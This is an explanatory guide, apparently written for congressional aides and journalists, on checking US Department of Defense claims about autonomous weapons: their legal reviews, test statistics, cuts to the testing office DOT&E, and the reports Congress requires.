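The Army and Navy rules required a permanent file of legal opinions. DOD's lawyers often share these opinions with colleagues reviewing similar weapons and ask other legal offices to concur. If the Navy later bought an Army munition, it would still need its own review. Some Air Force weapons belong to special access programmes, which have tighter secrecy than their classification level normally requires. The Air Force's General Counsel, rather than its Judge Advocate General, reviews those weapons.

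The public generally sees no part of a weapon's legal review. The U.S. Department of Defense gives three reasons: legal advice is confidential, the file may contain a company's trade secrets, and parts of it may be classified. The first reason applies even to a weapon with no secret technology.

A few legal reviews of weapons are public. In 1988 the journal *The Army Lawyer* printed a memorandum by the Army's Judge Advocate General on using lasers as weapons against people. Sweden had recently proposed a ban and found no support, which the Judge Advocate General treated as an acknowledgement that such use was legal. Seven years later, states adopted a protocol banning lasers designed to blind. Because the memorandum is public, anyone can follow its argument, see how much of it rested on the state of diplomacy in 1988 and judge how well it still holds. No comparable opinion on an autonomous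 weapon appears to be public.

### Why the lawyer depends on the developer

Lawyers rely on other people's measurements to judge whether the example munition can tell a tank from a tractor, and the office that sends them the file is usually the one that wants the weapon approved.

The problem of relying on a seller's claims is older than AI. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (Lawand 2006) says that states buying a weapon should not rely on the seller's view of its legality, or on another government's. Justin McClelland warned in 2003 that sellers "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". DOD told SIPRI that its components do not rely solely on what suppliers say, and it has testers who can check performance separately. But its general policy does not specify what information a reviewing lawyer must consider,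 so the lawyer might not have seen the testers' results.

A checker should therefore find out which test reports the lawyer read and which software they covered. An omission can be as misleading as a false number. For example, a developer might truthfully report that the munition recognised 97% of armoured vehicles in trials, but not mention that every trial took place on a desert range. A lawyer with no training in machine learning might not think to ask how well it recognises them in other conditions, such as wet fields in autumn.

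Buchan thinks that reviewers need a good grasp of the technology but need not be engineers, and describes four ways in which AI makes even a well-informed review harder:

- Developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so a good test record may be "more luck than judgement".
- The training data may be incomplete, biased or artificial, in which case the system may behave unpredictably in surroundings it has not met before.
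- A system that goes on learning in service can develop behaviour that no test covered.
- An enemy can tamper with the software, or disguise a school bus so that the system takes it for a military transport.

According to Buchan, the technical experts must satisfy the reviewer that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they can't, the reviewer may have to limit the weapon to defensive use or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control throughout. If those limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewer may have to reject the weapon.

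The demand for explanation seems too strict if taken literally. Most neural networks would fail it, including some that make fewer mistakes than the soldiers they assist. DOD's three questions seem too lenient because they don't require an explanation, and unexplained success in one place is weak evidence that a weapon will work in another. Buchan's conditions are the more useful part of the proposal. A lawyer who can't find out why the munition works can still limit its use to the kinds of terrain where testers have seen it work.

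### Updates and changes of place

Software updates can make a legal opinion out of date, just as they can a senior approval. The U.S. Department of Defense says only that a modified weapon may need a new review, depending on the extent of the change. Britain's stated rule is stricter, as its Ministry of Defence promised in a 2016 paper to conduct a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. Australia's 2024 guide extends the review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service.

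Buchan rejects continuous review and would require a new review only after a material change. A military would need one if it changed a program that guards its own networks into one that pursues attackers into theirs, but not if it made a drone lighter to save fuel.

These examples are clear because anyone can see what has changed. The hard case for the example munition is again a retrained recognition model, because nobody can tell without testing it whether its mistakes have changed in a way that matters. The Army would have to test each update before deciding whether the lawyer needed to see it. One practical answer would be for the original opinion to set limits, such as a maximum error rate on farm vehicles, and to lapse if a new version exceeded them. That would work less well for a munition that learned in the field, because there would be no separate update to test.

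Buchan argues that a state must also review a weapon again when the state takes on new international obligations, and notes that Britain considers likely future law too. DOD told SIPRI that it would re-examine existing weapons if a new obligation required it.

Moving a weapon can also undermine its legal review as much as modifying it can. A legal opinion that assumes open desert is of little use in a valley with a refugee camp, even if the software is identical. At a 2023 expert meeting that Buchan cites, some participants said that soldiers and their legal advisers need to know the conditions under which reviewers approved an autonomous weapon. Otherwise they can't tell when they have gone beyond what the reviewers considered.

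In the US system, that information could easily get lost. The lawyer who advises a commander in the field often did not review the weapon, and the reviewer's opinion may be in a confidential file in Washington. A checker should ask whether the field adviser had the opinion, or at least a list of its conditions. Buchan considers informing commanders a main purpose of the review, along with keeping unlawful weapons off the battlefield.

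### Software that may never get a review

Decision-support systems can fall outside the US duty to conduct legal reviews of weapons. The Army definition that DOD quoted to SIPRI limits a weapon system to the weapon and those components that have "a direct injuring or damaging effect". Software that ranks buildings for a commander does not injure anyone directly.

The paragraph on legal compliance in U.S. Department of Defense (DOD) Directive 5000.01 requires both weapons and information systems to comply with the law of war, but it requires an attorney's review only for weapons. An official could therefore truthfully say that DOD requires its targeting software to comply with the law of war, even though no lawyer had to examine the software before DOD bought it.

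The case for including software in a weapon's legal review is stronger when the software is built into the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland told a United Nations meeting in 2017 that a review of a missile system must cover any targeting sensor that is a critical component. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as a single weapon system because it runs without a break from spotting a rocket to shooting it down. The argument for treating software and a weapon as one system is weaker when a person or a separate program stands between the software's recommendation and the weapon.

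Article 36 can still apply in that case, because it covers "means" of warfare as well as weapons. Lawyers now generally use this term for equipment that is not a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. In 2017 Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of SIPRI concluded that a surveillance system needs a review if it collects and processes information used in targeting. Buchan applies this test to three Israeli systems. Lavender marks people as suspected members of armed groups, Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes, and Gospel identifies buildings as targets. Buchan considers all three to be means of warfare, even though people make the final decisions. Israel has not joined the Protocol, so the conclusion matters more for states that have joined it and want similar software. In 2020 Klaudia Klonowska reached much the same conclusion on different grounds, arguing that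 such systems are at least methods of warfare.

The boundary of this category is hard to draw. Buchan leaves out software that only maps terrain or helps a pilot navigate. But a platform may combine maps with drone video and target lists, and an outdated map that omits a school can contribute to a bad strike just as a faulty target list can.

DOD's three questions suit weapons that cause physical damage directly. A program that ranks targets would pass almost automatically, because it causes no superfluous injury, belongs to no banned class and cannot strike anyone indiscriminately by itself. A useful review would have to examine how often the program is wrong, whether the display shows how uncertain its results are, and whether an analyst has time to disagree with them. These factors affect whether commanders can take the precautions that the law requires, and they depend more on training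 and office routine than on the program itself.

Buchan wants reviewers to consider all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law, which may limit mass surveillance. DOD told SIPRI that it would not generally consider human rights law in its reviews. The same program could therefore pass review in the United States and run into difficulty in a European country, even if the lawyers agreed on all the facts.

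DOD's lawyers already advise commanders and check the rules of engagement, and their advice at the time of a strike deals with the facts that matter most. DOD could therefore raise a serious objection that a separate review of the software would add little. But an adviser who sees a few dozen recommendations in one operation can't easily notice that the program misidentifies one kind of vehicle across thousands of them. Someone has to look at the software's whole record, and a legal review before purchase would at least give someone a reason to ask for it.

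### What other states disclose

In 2019, fewer than 20 countries, a small fraction of the Protocol's parties, were known to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, according to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*. The figure is old, and some governments may review weapons without saying so. But the ICRC's *Review of new weapons* also counts only a few countries with formal procedures, so most of the Protocol's parties probably do not comply with Article 36.

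Buchan collects what several of the more open governments have said:

| State | Party to the Protocol | What it has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No | Its procedures in detail, and an occasional opinion |
| Israel | No | That it considers reviews the best way to ensure its weapons are lawful |
| Britain | Yes | That it reviews changed systems again and does its own review of foreign equipment |
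| Australia | Yes | A 2024 guide, which allows approval with "employment considerations" |
| Netherlands and Switzerland | Yes | A joint paper on what counts as a weapon system and a method of warfare |
| Denmark | Yes | A manual that extends reviews to delivery systems |
| France | Yes | A proposal that states exchange information on procedures and agree on best practices |

Differences between countries' reviews affect what a checker can ask for. Denmark reviews delivery systems, while the US Navy's 2011 rules excluded ships and aircraft and covered only the weapons on them. A checker can infer from the phrase "employment considerations" in Australia's guide that a weapon may have been approved with limits on its use.

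Almost all of this concerns procedure. None of these states is known to publish its legal opinions routinely, so outsiders can compare the rules but can seldom tell how carefully anyone followed them. In 2022 six governments, including those of Britain, Australia and the United States, proposed good practices for autonomous weapons that also left the opinions confidential.

The British rule on foreign equipment adds a second legal review. If Britain bought the example munition from the United States, British lawyers would have to write their own opinion, whatever the Americans had concluded. The British lawyers would answer to a different government and apply a treaty that does not bind the United States. But unless Britain ran its own trials, they would probably read the same test results from the developer.

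## Judging the test evidence

Lawyers in either country would need those test results to assess a claim that a weapon can tell a tank from a bus. All recognition software makes some mistakes, so they would need to know how often the munition misidentifies a bus as a tank at different distances, in different weather and among different traffic. A commander who has no idea of this error rate cannot judge whether an attack is likely to cause excessive civilian harm.

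### Which error rate to ask for

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems, defines three common measures. Accuracy is the share of all classifications that are correct. Precision is the share of positive identifications that are correct. For the example munition, it is the share of objects identified as armoured vehicles that really are armoured vehicles. Recall is the share of real armoured vehicles that the software finds.

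These measures can support different conclusions. Suppose the munition's software finds 95% of armoured vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for armoured ones. The table shows the results for 1,000 vehicles in each of two places.

| | Farming valley | Front line |
|---|---|---|
| Armoured vehicles present | 20 | 500 |
| Civilian vehicles present | 980 | 500 |
| Armoured vehicles found | 19 | 475 |
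| Civilian vehicles mistaken for armoured | About 10 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 97% |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| Precision | 66% | 99% |

Accuracy is higher in the valley, but a third of the vehicles the munition would attack there are civilian. A checker should therefore ask how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for targets and what mix of traffic the Army expects where it plans to use the weapon.

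The tests should count more than misidentification. The Department of Defense directive on autonomous weapons aims to minimise "unintended engagements", which include unacceptable collateral damage as well as attacks on the wrong target. A munition that correctly identifies a tank could still cause unacceptable collateral damage if the tank is parked beside a full bus. The directive's definition of failure also covers operator mistakes, jamming and decoys. A supplier that leaves out the runs in which a soldier pressed the wrong button will therefore understate the failure rate as the directive defines it.

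### Who runs the tests

A weapon normally goes through several stages of testing, starting with tests by its maker. In developmental testing, government engineers find out whether the design meets its technical requirements and what needs fixing. In operational testing, the armed service's test agency tries the weapon under realistic conditions, with the kind of troops who will use it. Live-fire testing examines how well the weapon destroys its targets and survives attack. Testing should continue after the service has accepted the weapon.

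DOT&E mostly oversees operational and live-fire tests rather than running them. It approves the test plans for major programmes and others on its oversight list, evaluates the results, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests. Congress wanted someone outside the services to judge the tests, because a service that has spent years on a weapon has reasons to want a good result.

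The stages of testing are becoming less distinct. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends replacing the old sequence with a continuum in which the maker's tests, developmental tests and operational tests overlap. This makes sense for software that changes every month, but it can make it hard to tell who produced a result. For each result, a checker should find out who chose the test cases, who ran them and who decided what counted as a failure.

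### What DOD's guidance requires

NOTUS observed in June that Directive 3000.09 has no specific testing protocols for AI. The 2024 manual partly fills this gap, and it covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. Its most useful rule for a checker concerns four sets of data:

- Developers use training data to build the model.
- They use validation data to adjust its settings.
- Developers and testers share a test set, so that both measure the model in the same way.
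- Testers keep an independent test set, which has no examples in common with the other three and which the developers never see.

The independent test set should resemble real operations and include examples unlike those in the training data. A score on the shared set is weaker evidence, because developers can adjust the model until it does well on those particular pictures. An official who quotes a score should be able to say which set it came from.

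The Department of Defense manual also requires programme managers to give testers access to the training data and technical specifications. The test strategy must include a "model card", a short document that describes a model's purpose, performance and limits. If the example munition has been through this process, its model card would be a good first document to request.

However, the manual does not apply to generative AI or to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. DOD intends to add both once test procedures mature. The manual's procedures could cover software in Maven that recognises vehicles in drone video, but not the language model that US forces were using in the same platform during the Iran strikes. Other DOD rules on testing may still apply to that model, but an official could not cite this manual as evidence that anyone had tested it properly.

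DOD's guidance on developmental testing is advisory. The autonomy guidebook leaves out "human decision aids that do not physically act", and for AI methods it refers readers to a companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The autonomy guidebook warns that "black box" components, whose inner workings testers cannot inspect, have unknown performance in untested situations, and that DOD's measures of how people and autonomous systems work together are not yet mature.

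In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations to bring DOD's test policies closer to leading practice, such as by involving testers earlier. DOD agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the example munition encounters *n* civilian vehicles in trials and attacks none of them. If its true error rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the error rate at which that chance falls to 5%. If the true rate were any higher, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in the trials would have been more than 95%.

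When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the upper bound is roughly 3/*n*. By the exact formula, testers need 299 trials without a failure to support an error rate below 1 in 100, and 2,995 to support one below 1 in 1,000. If the munition attacks one tractor, they need 473 trials in all, rather than 299, to support a rate below 1 in 100. They must also have fixed that number in advance, because the bound doesn't hold if they keep adding trials until the result looks good.

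Demonstrations with few trials prove very little. A munition that wrongly attacks one tractor in twenty has about a 60% chance of making no mistakes in ten trials with tractors.

Even 299 clean trials may not be reassuring, because they cannot show that the error rate is much lower than 1 in 100. If a brigade's munitions pass 5,000 civilian vehicles during a campaign, that rate would mean about 50 wrongful attacks, though the true rate may be much lower. With 2,995 clean trials, the corresponding figure is about five wrongful attacks.

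The trials must also be independent. Filming ten tractors thirty times each produces 300 results, but if the software's mistakes depend entirely on the type of tractor, the testers have in effect run only ten trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to 26%.

Few programmes could afford thousands of live flights, so testers rely heavily on recorded video and simulation. This is reasonable for testing recognition software. But replaying video doesn't test whether the seeker works while vibrating, or whether the munition stops when a soldier orders it to, so some live trials of the whole weapon are necessary.

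### When the software changes

If the Army spreads 300 trials evenly over twelve monthly versions, each version gets 25, and the upper bound on each version's error rate is about 11%. The Army can combine the results only if it assumes that the updates didn't change the error rate, which is what the tests are meant to check. Running 299 trials on every version would take 3,588 trials a year.

After initial operational testing, the Department of Defense directive requires appropriate testing of any further change to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". It also requires additional testing of each new or revised "operating state" to find out how the weapon behaves in it. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole system.

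The glossary defines an operating state only as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". Searching, tracking and attacking would presumably count as separate states. A retrained recognition model could make different mistakes without changing any of them. On the Congressional Research Service's reading, machine learning can change the operating state, but on a narrower reading the Army could say that the June update created no new state. The Army would still have to show that critical safety features had not degraded. The directive does not define those features, which ought to include the ability to tell tractors from tanks.

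Both rules apply "as directed by the DOT&E". The directive makes the services responsible for testing changes even to weapons that are not on DOT&E's oversight list, but does not specify how much retesting an unlisted weapon needs if DOT&E has given no direction. The manual requires each programme to set criteria that trigger new operational tests after fielding. A checker should ask whether DOT&E gave any direction and what the programme's own plan says.

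Testers could retest each new version of the recognition software overnight on a stored set of 2,995 recorded encounters with civilian vehicles. They would have to withhold the recordings from the developers and add new ones regularly, or the software might gradually come to fit the test. Retesting is worthwhile even when the training data have not changed because, according to the manual, repeated training on identical data can produce different models.

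### When the place or the enemy changes

A test result applies only to conditions like those in the test. Suppose the Army runs 299 clean trials, 290 of them on a desert range and nine in wet farmland. The overall upper bound on the failure rate is 1%, but the bound for farmland alone is 28%. If the Army then sends the munition to a farming region in autumn, the 28% bound is the relevant one. More desert trials would lower the overall bound without changing the one for farmland.

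An adapting enemy is a harder problem because it can look for cases in which the munition fails, whereas the calculation assumes that the vehicles in the trials are a fair sample of those the munition will encounter. Soldiers might hide tanks under farm canopies, or fit civilian trucks with frames that look like gun barrels. If one such trick works nine times out of ten, an earlier error rate of 1 in 1,000 doesn't predict the error rate once the enemy starts using it, however many ordinary trials were run.

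The directive requires testing against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The manual adds attacks on the AI itself, such as corrupting its training data. In practice, a test team has to play the enemy and try to fool the munition. The team's success rate would not estimate the error rate in combat, because the team is deliberately looking for weaknesses. A checker can learn which tricks the team tried, how long it spent, how much it knew about the software, and whether the maker fixed the weaknesses the team found. These findings will go out of date as the enemy learns.

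### The cuts to DOT&E

All this takes skilled testers, and DOT&E has far fewer of them than it had in early 2025. On 27 May that year, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that authorised civilian positions fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, then recovered to 45 by September 2025. A letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), puts the initial cuts at about 74% of staff and almost 80% of the budget.

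The staff for land and expeditionary warfare would probably handle an Army munition. According to GAO, that group went from 19 authorised positions to four, and had five in January 2026. DOT&E also closed a directorate whose work included emerging technologies, Defense News reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), although it set up new units for cyber and space.

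The remaining action officers, who assess individual weapons, told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or ones in fields they did not know well. Electronic warfare was one of the gaps, which matters for any weapon that an enemy can jam or deceive. The order also ended contract support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that managed DOD's test data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months.

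The number of programmes on DOT&E's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, so the staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. DOT&E decided that other programmes no longer needed oversight.

The clearest sign that fielding may outpace testing comes from the "middle tier of acquisition", a route for buying weapons quickly that skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024, Congress provided $10.6 million to "enable increased oversight" of these programmes, but in February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 were on DOT&E's list. The law does not explicitly assign DOT&E to oversee them, and action officers feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire testing. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026), a bill, would have DOT&E ensure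 realistic testing of the AI systems the bill covers, however the services bought them.

If the Army bought the example munition through the middle tier, DOT&E would probably not oversee it. Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic operational testing, but the Army's own test agency could plan, run and judge the tests without DOT&E's approval. Although that agency is separate from the programme office, it is part of the Army, which would be buying the weapon.

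GAO found a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented" shortfalls, but it did not identify a weapon that had done so. The warning rests partly on interviews with action officers, who had reason to object to the loss of their colleagues. But they are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to check, and the staffing figures support their account.

### DOD's reasons and its response

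In his order, Hegseth said that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" in DOT&E that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). In a November 2025 speech on buying weapons, he argued more broadly: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

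Hegseth's argument has some merit. Troops who wait years for a better weapon have to fight with a worse one, and GAO found that the reorganisation streamlined some processes. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former senior officials said the cuts could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing critical independent oversight. The argument supports shorter tests better than it supports fewer testers, because designing a quick test that still catches a bad software update takes more expertise than repeating a slow one.

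DOD gave GAO technical comments on a draft, which GAO incorporated where appropriate, but the published report contains no DOD rebuttal. The Pentagon did not immediately answer Breaking Defense's questions about the findings. By May 2026, DOT&E had missed a deadline to report to Congress on how the reorganisation affected testing, though in June it was analysing its workload. In their letter, the committee members complain that DOD had still provided no analysis to justify the cuts.

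By 31 July 2026, all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, according to the Office of Senator Warren. The reports summarised test findings on major weapons, so outsiders could compare them with what officials said about the same weapons. The law still requires DOT&E to give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report.

### Signs of weak evidence

A checker will often see only a summary of the tests, or a sentence about them in a press release. Some omissions from these accounts are reasons to doubt the result even if every number is correct.

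- There is no software version number.
- The conditions are missing, such as the terrain, weather, mix of vehicles, enemy countermeasures and number of trials.
- All the results come from the supplier. They may be honest, but the supplier chose the cases and could have trained the software on similar ones.
- Nobody tested the operator and the machine together.

The last omission is easy to overlook because a score for the software alone can look like a score for the whole weapon. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a component may not correlate directly with operational performance.

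One version of the example munition sends a picture of each vehicle to a soldier for a decision. If the software wrongly proposes one civilian vehicle in twenty, and the soldier rejects nine out of ten of these mistakes, the combined error rate is 1 in 200. But if the soldier is tired, has three seconds for each picture, or is fooled by the same blurred shapes as the software, the rate could be close to 1 in 20. Finding the actual rate requires testing soldiers with the munition at the pace they would face in combat. The manual requires testers to evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, so a checker can ask for those results. Without them, a checker who is assured that a human makes the final decision still knows little about how many mistakes that human will catch.

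## Using the reports that Congress requires

DOD keeps most of its approvals, legal opinions and test reports to itself, but since 2023 Congress has required it to report some of what they contain. The reports go mainly to the four congressional defence committees (the armed services and appropriations committees of the House and Senate). An aide to one of these committees can therefore check claims about autonomous weapons that outsiders have to take on trust.

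### The five duties

Five provisions of the yearly defence acts matter most. Three concern autonomous weapons, and two concern military AI more broadly.

| Provision | What DOD must provide | Deadline | Recipients and form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 251, fiscal 2024 act | A description of each change to Directive 3000.09 and the reasons for it | 30 days after the change | Notice to the defence committees |
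| Section 1066, fiscal 2025 act | Lists of lethal autonomous weapons approved, waived, under review and not approved | 31 December 2025, then yearly through 2029 | Unclassified report to the defence committees, with an optional classified annex |
| Section 1061, fiscal 2026 act (10 U.S.C. 130g) | The reason for each waiver, the system it covers and how long it should last | 30 days after the waiver | Same as section 1066 |
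| Section 1533, fiscal 2026 act | A standard framework for assessing AI models, then assessments of major AI systems | 1 June 2027 and 1 January 2028 | Briefings to the defence committees within 30 days of major milestones |
| Section 1535, fiscal 2026 act | A steering committee's report on advanced AI | 31 January 2027 | Report to the relevant committees |

The Congressional Research Service describes section 251 as a duty to notify, while *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as a duty to brief. An aide would want the explanation in writing, because a briefing may leave no written record to compare with the old text. The duty applies only when DOD changes the directive, so missing the President's September deadline for an update did not in itself breach section 251.

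Congress passed section 1066 when Pentagon officials were "tight-lipped" about which weapons had gone through senior review, according to DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments of autonomous weapons*. The section, *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, requires DOD to give dates for approvals and waivers, but not for refusals. Although its title mentions deployment, none of the four lists has to show where a weapon is, how many units have it or whether any unit has it. DOD doesn't have to give the software version either. An entry for the example munition could consist of its name and one date, even if the Army had updated the software twelve times since then.

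A weapon could also be missing from all four lists while DOD is developing it. The first list covers weapons that senior officials have approved "for use". If the example munition had passed the review before development but had not yet started the review before fielding, DOD could argue that it was neither approved for use nor under review. An aide should ask for the approvals from both reviews.

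Section 1061 created the duty to report waivers and added legal reviews to the yearly lists. DOD must now list any lethal autonomous weapon for which it waived a legal review under the directive, and any weapon that failed one. The directive is unclear about whether officials can waive the legal review, so even one listed waiver would show that DOD reads the directive as allowing it.

The duty to report waivers is permanent. It also applies to any directive that replaces 3000.09, according to the U.S. Code's *Notification Requirements for Waivers Issued Under Department of Defense Guidance*. The duty covers all autonomous weapons, while the yearly lists cover only lethal ones, and section 1066 does not define "lethal". Congress created the duty in December 2025, so DOD did not have to send notices for older waivers. Those waivers should be in the first yearly report, but the Secretary of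 Defense decides which earlier periods are relevant to it.

None of these three provisions covers decision-support systems, but Section 1533 should cover some of them. It requires a team led by the CDAO to develop a framework that includes performance standards, testing procedures and compliance with ethical principles. DOD must then assess every "major" AI system. According to Basumallik and colleagues, a system is major if it has at least 500 users a year in the department. Systems used only for research, development or testing do not count. A platform as widely used as Maven would presumably qualify, but a targeting program used by forty analysts at one headquarters would not, even if it proposed most of the targets in a campaign. Congress set no minimum level of performance, so DOD could complete an assessment on time with a framework that almost any system would pass.

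The steering committee under section 1535 is less useful for checking a particular claim. In its report, the committee must propose policies for governing advanced AI and analyse what adversaries are doing, but it need not examine whether any existing system complies with the rules. The Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the committee. The law gives it no staff or budget of its own and requires it to meet only once every three months. DOD was due to set it up by 1 April 2026, but as of 30 June no public material showed whether it had, according to Basumallik and colleagues.

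### Whether the first yearly list arrived

There is no public confirmation that DOD delivered the first section 1066 report, which was due on 31 December 2025. The Congressional Research Service described the reporting requirement in March 2026, and again in April in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), without mentioning a delivered report. Basumallik and colleagues did the same in July.

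This silence is only weak evidence that the report is missing. The law requires DOD to send the report to the committees, not to publish it, and committee staff may have received it on time and seen no reason to announce it. An aide to any of the four committees could probably find out with a phone call. A journalist could ask the committees whether they have the report and request the unclassified part. If DOD says the whole report is secret, that would conflict with the law, which allows a classified annex but requires the report itself to be unclassified.

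The second report is due on 31 December 2026. If Congress never received the first, the second will legally be the first report "submitted" and will have to cover all earlier periods that the Secretary considers relevant. A missed deadline should therefore not keep old approvals and waivers out of the record.

### Comparing the documents

An aide can compare a yearly report with the waiver notices, the budget and the test schedules. The budget documents show what DOD plans to develop and buy, and roughly when. The test schedules show when troops will try a weapon and when the results should be ready. An aide can start with DOT&E's oversight list, though it leaves out most middle-tier programmes.

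The aide should match systems by name and date, because two lists can have the same number of waivers but describe different weapons. Approval for use should come after realistic tests and before fielding, so an approval dated after fielding could be evidence of a breach.

A running register of waivers also helps, because each report after the first covers only the period since the previous one. Suppose DOD grants a waiver in February 2026, expects it to last six months and then extends it for two years. The notice would show six months, the report for 2026 would list the waiver, and the report for 2027 could omit it. Basumallik and colleagues propose requiring DOD to tell the committees about extensions. Until Congress requires this, the aide can note when each waiver should end and ask on that day whether it has ended.

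### A hypothetical case in which the lists disagree

In this invented example, the committee received its first yearly report on 31 December 2025 and its second on 31 December 2026. During 2026 it also received four waiver notices. When the aide matches the notices to the second report system by system, the documents disagree about three systems. Comparing only the totals would suggest that one waiver is missing, because the report lists three.

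| System | Waiver notice | Second yearly report |
|---|---|---|
| Attack drone | Waiver signed 2 March | Waiver dated 2 March |
| Armed boat | Waiver signed 11 May | Waiver dated 11 May |
| Interceptor that catches drones in a net | Waiver signed 8 April | Absent |
| Armed ground robot | Waiver signed 28 December 2025, notice received 20 January | Absent |
| Anti-radar drone | None | Waiver dated 3 June |

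The interceptor may be missing from the yearly list because it is not lethal. If so, DOD had to send a notice about it but did not have to list it. The ground robot's waiver was signed three days before the first report, so the aide should look for it there. If the first report also omits it, DOD has left the waiver out of both reports and should correct the record.

The anti-radar drone is the serious case. DOD dates the waiver to 3 June, so the notice was due by 3 July, but the committee never got one. Unless somebody lost the notice or recorded the wrong date, DOD broke the law that requires it to report waivers. The waiver may still have been justified.

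The same report gives 10 September as the date officials approved the example munition for use. The Army's test schedule shows that an operational test ended on 20 November, and the budget documents show deliveries to a brigade from August. Neither date proves a breach, since the brigade may have used the first munitions only for training, and an earlier test may have satisfied the officials. The aide should ask which test report the officials had on 10 September, which software it covered, and when the brigade could first have used the munition in combat.

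### A hypothetical case in which the lists agree

In a second invented case, the committee has received three waiver notices, and the yearly report lists the same three waivers with the same dates. Every approval comes after the relevant tests and before fielding.

The aide then lists every armed system in the budget whose description mentions finding or recognising targets by itself. Six of the nine appear in the yearly reports. Of the other three, two are homing missiles that crews fire at ships they have already chosen, so they plausibly count as semi-autonomous. The third is the version of the example munition that sends a soldier a picture of each vehicle and waits for a decision.

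The Army classified this version as semi-autonomous and therefore exempt from senior review. Nobody approved it, rejected it or granted it a waiver, so there was nothing to report, and both documents can be complete and accurate without mentioning it. If the Army's classification was wrong, DOD would have breached Directive 3000.09 but perhaps not section 1066, which covers only weapons that went through the review or received a waiver.

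If the test records show that soldiers accepted 228 of the 240 pictures they received, usually within two seconds, the aide has a reason to ask for the Army's written explanations of the exemption, which none of the five provisions requires DOD to send to Congress automatically. The aide also has a reason to ask whether the munition still has a mode that attacks without the soldier. These figures wouldn't prove that the classification was wrong.

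Agreement between the notices and the yearly report is weak evidence because both probably draw on the same office's files. A weapon missing from those files would be missing from both. The budget and the test schedule are better cross-checks because other offices prepare them for other purposes. They are still far from complete, since a secret programme may not appear in any budget document the aide can read.

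### Late reports and lost reports

DOD writes every report that the aide is comparing, and few people outside the department ever see them. GAO's *Defense Management* (2022) found that DOD's legislative affairs office could take three to six months to identify new reporting duties and assign them to the right part of the department. With a delay that long, the first notice required by the law on waivers could fall due months before anyone in DOD knew whose job it was to send it. Other parts of the department often search new laws for themselves, which reduces this risk.

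DOD also did not consistently track whether reports were on time. About two-thirds of its active reporting duties had no fixed due date because they depended on another event, such as a waiver. Amendments caused confusion because the tracking system identified each duty by its original legal citation. Section 1066 is an amended duty, since Congress changed it a year after passing it. The system could also list a report as late when it had arrived on time, because officials sometimes took a long time to record deliveries.

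Storage matters to the aide almost as much as punctuality, because comparing this year's list with last year's requires finding the old one. DOD mainly delivered paper copies before the pandemic, and committee staff told GAO that they had no easy way to find old reports. DOD was planning electronic delivery and a database for Congress at the time of GAO's audit, and it accepted both of the audit's recommendations, so some of these problems may since have been fixed. Officials thought a public database was feasible but would raise security concerns.

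Missing a deadline rarely carries an automatic penalty, and none of the three provisions on autonomous weapons contains one. In practice, Congress has to notice a late report and decide to act.

Late reports can disprove a broad compliance claim. In June 2026 a Defense Department official told NOTUS that the military "operates in full compliance with all U.S. laws". Six months earlier, Congress had passed a defence act that referred to overdue quarterly reports on "execute orders" (orders to begin military operations), and the Senate Armed Services Committee was still demanding overdue reports that June. None of this suggests that a weapon or a strike was unlawful, but an aide could fairly reply that the department was not complying with all US laws if it had missed even one reporting deadline set by law.

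### Reports drafted by AI

DOD now uses AI to write some of the reports that Congress requires. At a Hudson Institute event in June 2026, Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the department's chief technology officer, said that staff load the relevant papers into an AI tool. He said the tool drafts a report in five hours that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Rogelberg (2026) reported the remarks in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*. DOD did not respond to a request for comment.

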